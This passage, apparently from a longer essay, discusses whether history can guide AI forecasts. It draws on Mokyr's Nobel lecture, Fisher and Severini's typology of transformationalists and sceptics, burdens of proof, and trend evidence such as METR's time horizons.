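Joel Mokyr seems to have taken both sides within two days. On 7 December 2025, before receiving his Nobel prize, he visited the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA). He said there that the lessons of history are almost completely useless because life today differs radically from the past "on every dimension you can think of" (IVA, *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!*, 2025).

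The next day, Mokyr gave a Nobel lecture based almost entirely on history. He argued that if we understand what made people inventive in the past, "and if the patterns of the past hold up", the same conditions are even stronger today. The conditions he drew from Europe between 1450 and 1750 included a competitive market for ideas and the freedom of creative people to move.

Taken literally, the two statements conflict. If almost nothing from the past applies, the examples of Torricelli and Lister can't teach us much about future growth. The conflict mostly disappears if Mokyr meant that we can't use history to predict outcomes, such as how long a transition takes or whether it ends well. He uses history mainly to find mechanisms, such as the feedback between science and instruments, and then checks whether they still operate.

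Mokyr's October 2025 interview with Marketplace, *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*, supports this reading. He says that earlier technological changes worked out reasonably well because they were slow enough for institutions to adjust, and that institutions will fall behind if change becomes very quick. He makes a similar point in his lecture by comparing technological change with evolution, in which species can adapt to gradual change but sudden shocks may cause mass extinctions.

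This use of history partly answers Tooze. An analogy misleads when people assume the same outcome will happen again, but it can still help them find out what the outcome depended on. The delay with electric motors depended on old factories and expensive power. Whether AI will face a similar delay therefore depends on conditions in today's firms, including how much of the installation AI can do itself.

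The mechanisms Mokyr describes may also change. People were involved at every step of his feedback loop, and he calls AI a research assistant. If AI came to do most research itself, the loop might run faster than it ever has, and past examples would not show how much faster.

### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement about AI is mostly a philosophical one about history and technological change. They divide the participants into transformationalists and sceptics, each with a strong and a weak form.

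| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil) | It probably will (Nick Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully predict so far ahead (Margaret Boden) | Prediction is possible, but progress will slow (Theodore Modis) |

Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that the Singularity was more certain than the technical steps that would lead to it. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in 2009 that the Singularity depends on technological progress continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both were likely but not certain.

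Fisher and Severini then identify three questions that every position has to answer, at least by assumption:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
2. Over what period does it make sense to predict technology?
3. Will progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

For the third question, they compare how fast innovations and bottlenecks grow. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates, but it stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster.

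They conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. Someone who expects AGI soon has to show that machine intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that history follows a fairly constant pattern over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The strong form of this view also requires certainty about all three.

Nobody can be certain that chips, money and political permission will keep coming, which is a good argument against the strong claim that AGI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini also point out that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that expect AGI will race to build it first. Palmer and Liu worry that people who call a change inevitable are excusing their own part in it.

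The weak form needs less than the argument requires. A forecast of AGI by 2029 needs about three more years of rapid progress, not endless exponential growth, so an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would be sufficient. History also doesn't have to follow a constant pattern, since Hanson forecasts that the pattern will change again.

People who expect continuity also have to defend their view, because not every trend can continue. METR's time horizons have been growing about sevenfold a year. At that rate, the five-hour horizon of January 2026 would grow to about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, by January 2030. Someone who expects output per worker to keep growing by 2 percent a year has to argue that this trend will break, that the measure greatly overstates useful ability, or that firms will be slow to use what the models can do. Epoch AI's office tests give some support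 to the second argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the third. All three are reasonable, but each needs its own evidence.

People who extrapolate the AI trend also have to explain why AI would affect economic growth differently from electricity and computers, which changed the growth rate only modestly. They usually answer that AI could replace labour in general, whereas earlier machines replaced it task by task. Past growth rates can't confirm this, because it is a claim about what AI will be able to do.

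Forecasters don't need a burden of proof, which is useful in court because one side has to win even if the evidence is poor. A forecaster who gives transformation by 2036 a 10 percent chance is also giving its absence a 90 percent chance, and needs reasons for both numbers.

### What evidence has settled since

In January 2025, Fisher and Severini thought that none of the three questions had answers that could be scientifically proven. Parts of all three have since become easier to test.

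The first question has changed most. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for real understanding, however well the program performs. No proof or test score can refute that, but economic forecasts depend on machines' ability to do the work rather than their understanding, and people can now test that ability directly. Fisher and Severini also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour won't outperform humans where good information about the desired outcome is missing. That still fits the models' weakness in tasks that need judgement, but it no longer applies to much of mathematics, where a computer can check the result and reward a model for methods no person has shown it.

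The second question matters less now because the forecasts have become shorter. Acemoglu limited his 2024 estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years, partly because he distrusted longer forecasts, and Hassabis's and Legg's dates for AGI now fall inside that period. A strong sceptic can still refuse to discuss 2100, but that no longer justifies avoiding the question of AGI. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also show that people can measure how quickly forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead, at least for costs.

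The third question remains the most open. Fisher and Severini cite falling research productivity as a sign of possible stagnation, but The Roots of Progress replies that research productivity was already falling when economic growth was at its highest. An essay from Open Philanthropy adds that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, though it doesn't rule out that this one is different. So we can't tell from the decline whether progress will stagnate or speed up.

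Nobody can count innovations and bottlenecks on a common scale, but laboratories can measure whether better models shorten the time to the next improvement. In October 2026, the two available measurements, METR's for Anthropic and Google DeepMind's for itself, disagreed. Repeating both with the growth in compute held constant would show whether AI was making further progress easier or whether progress came mainly from using more chips.
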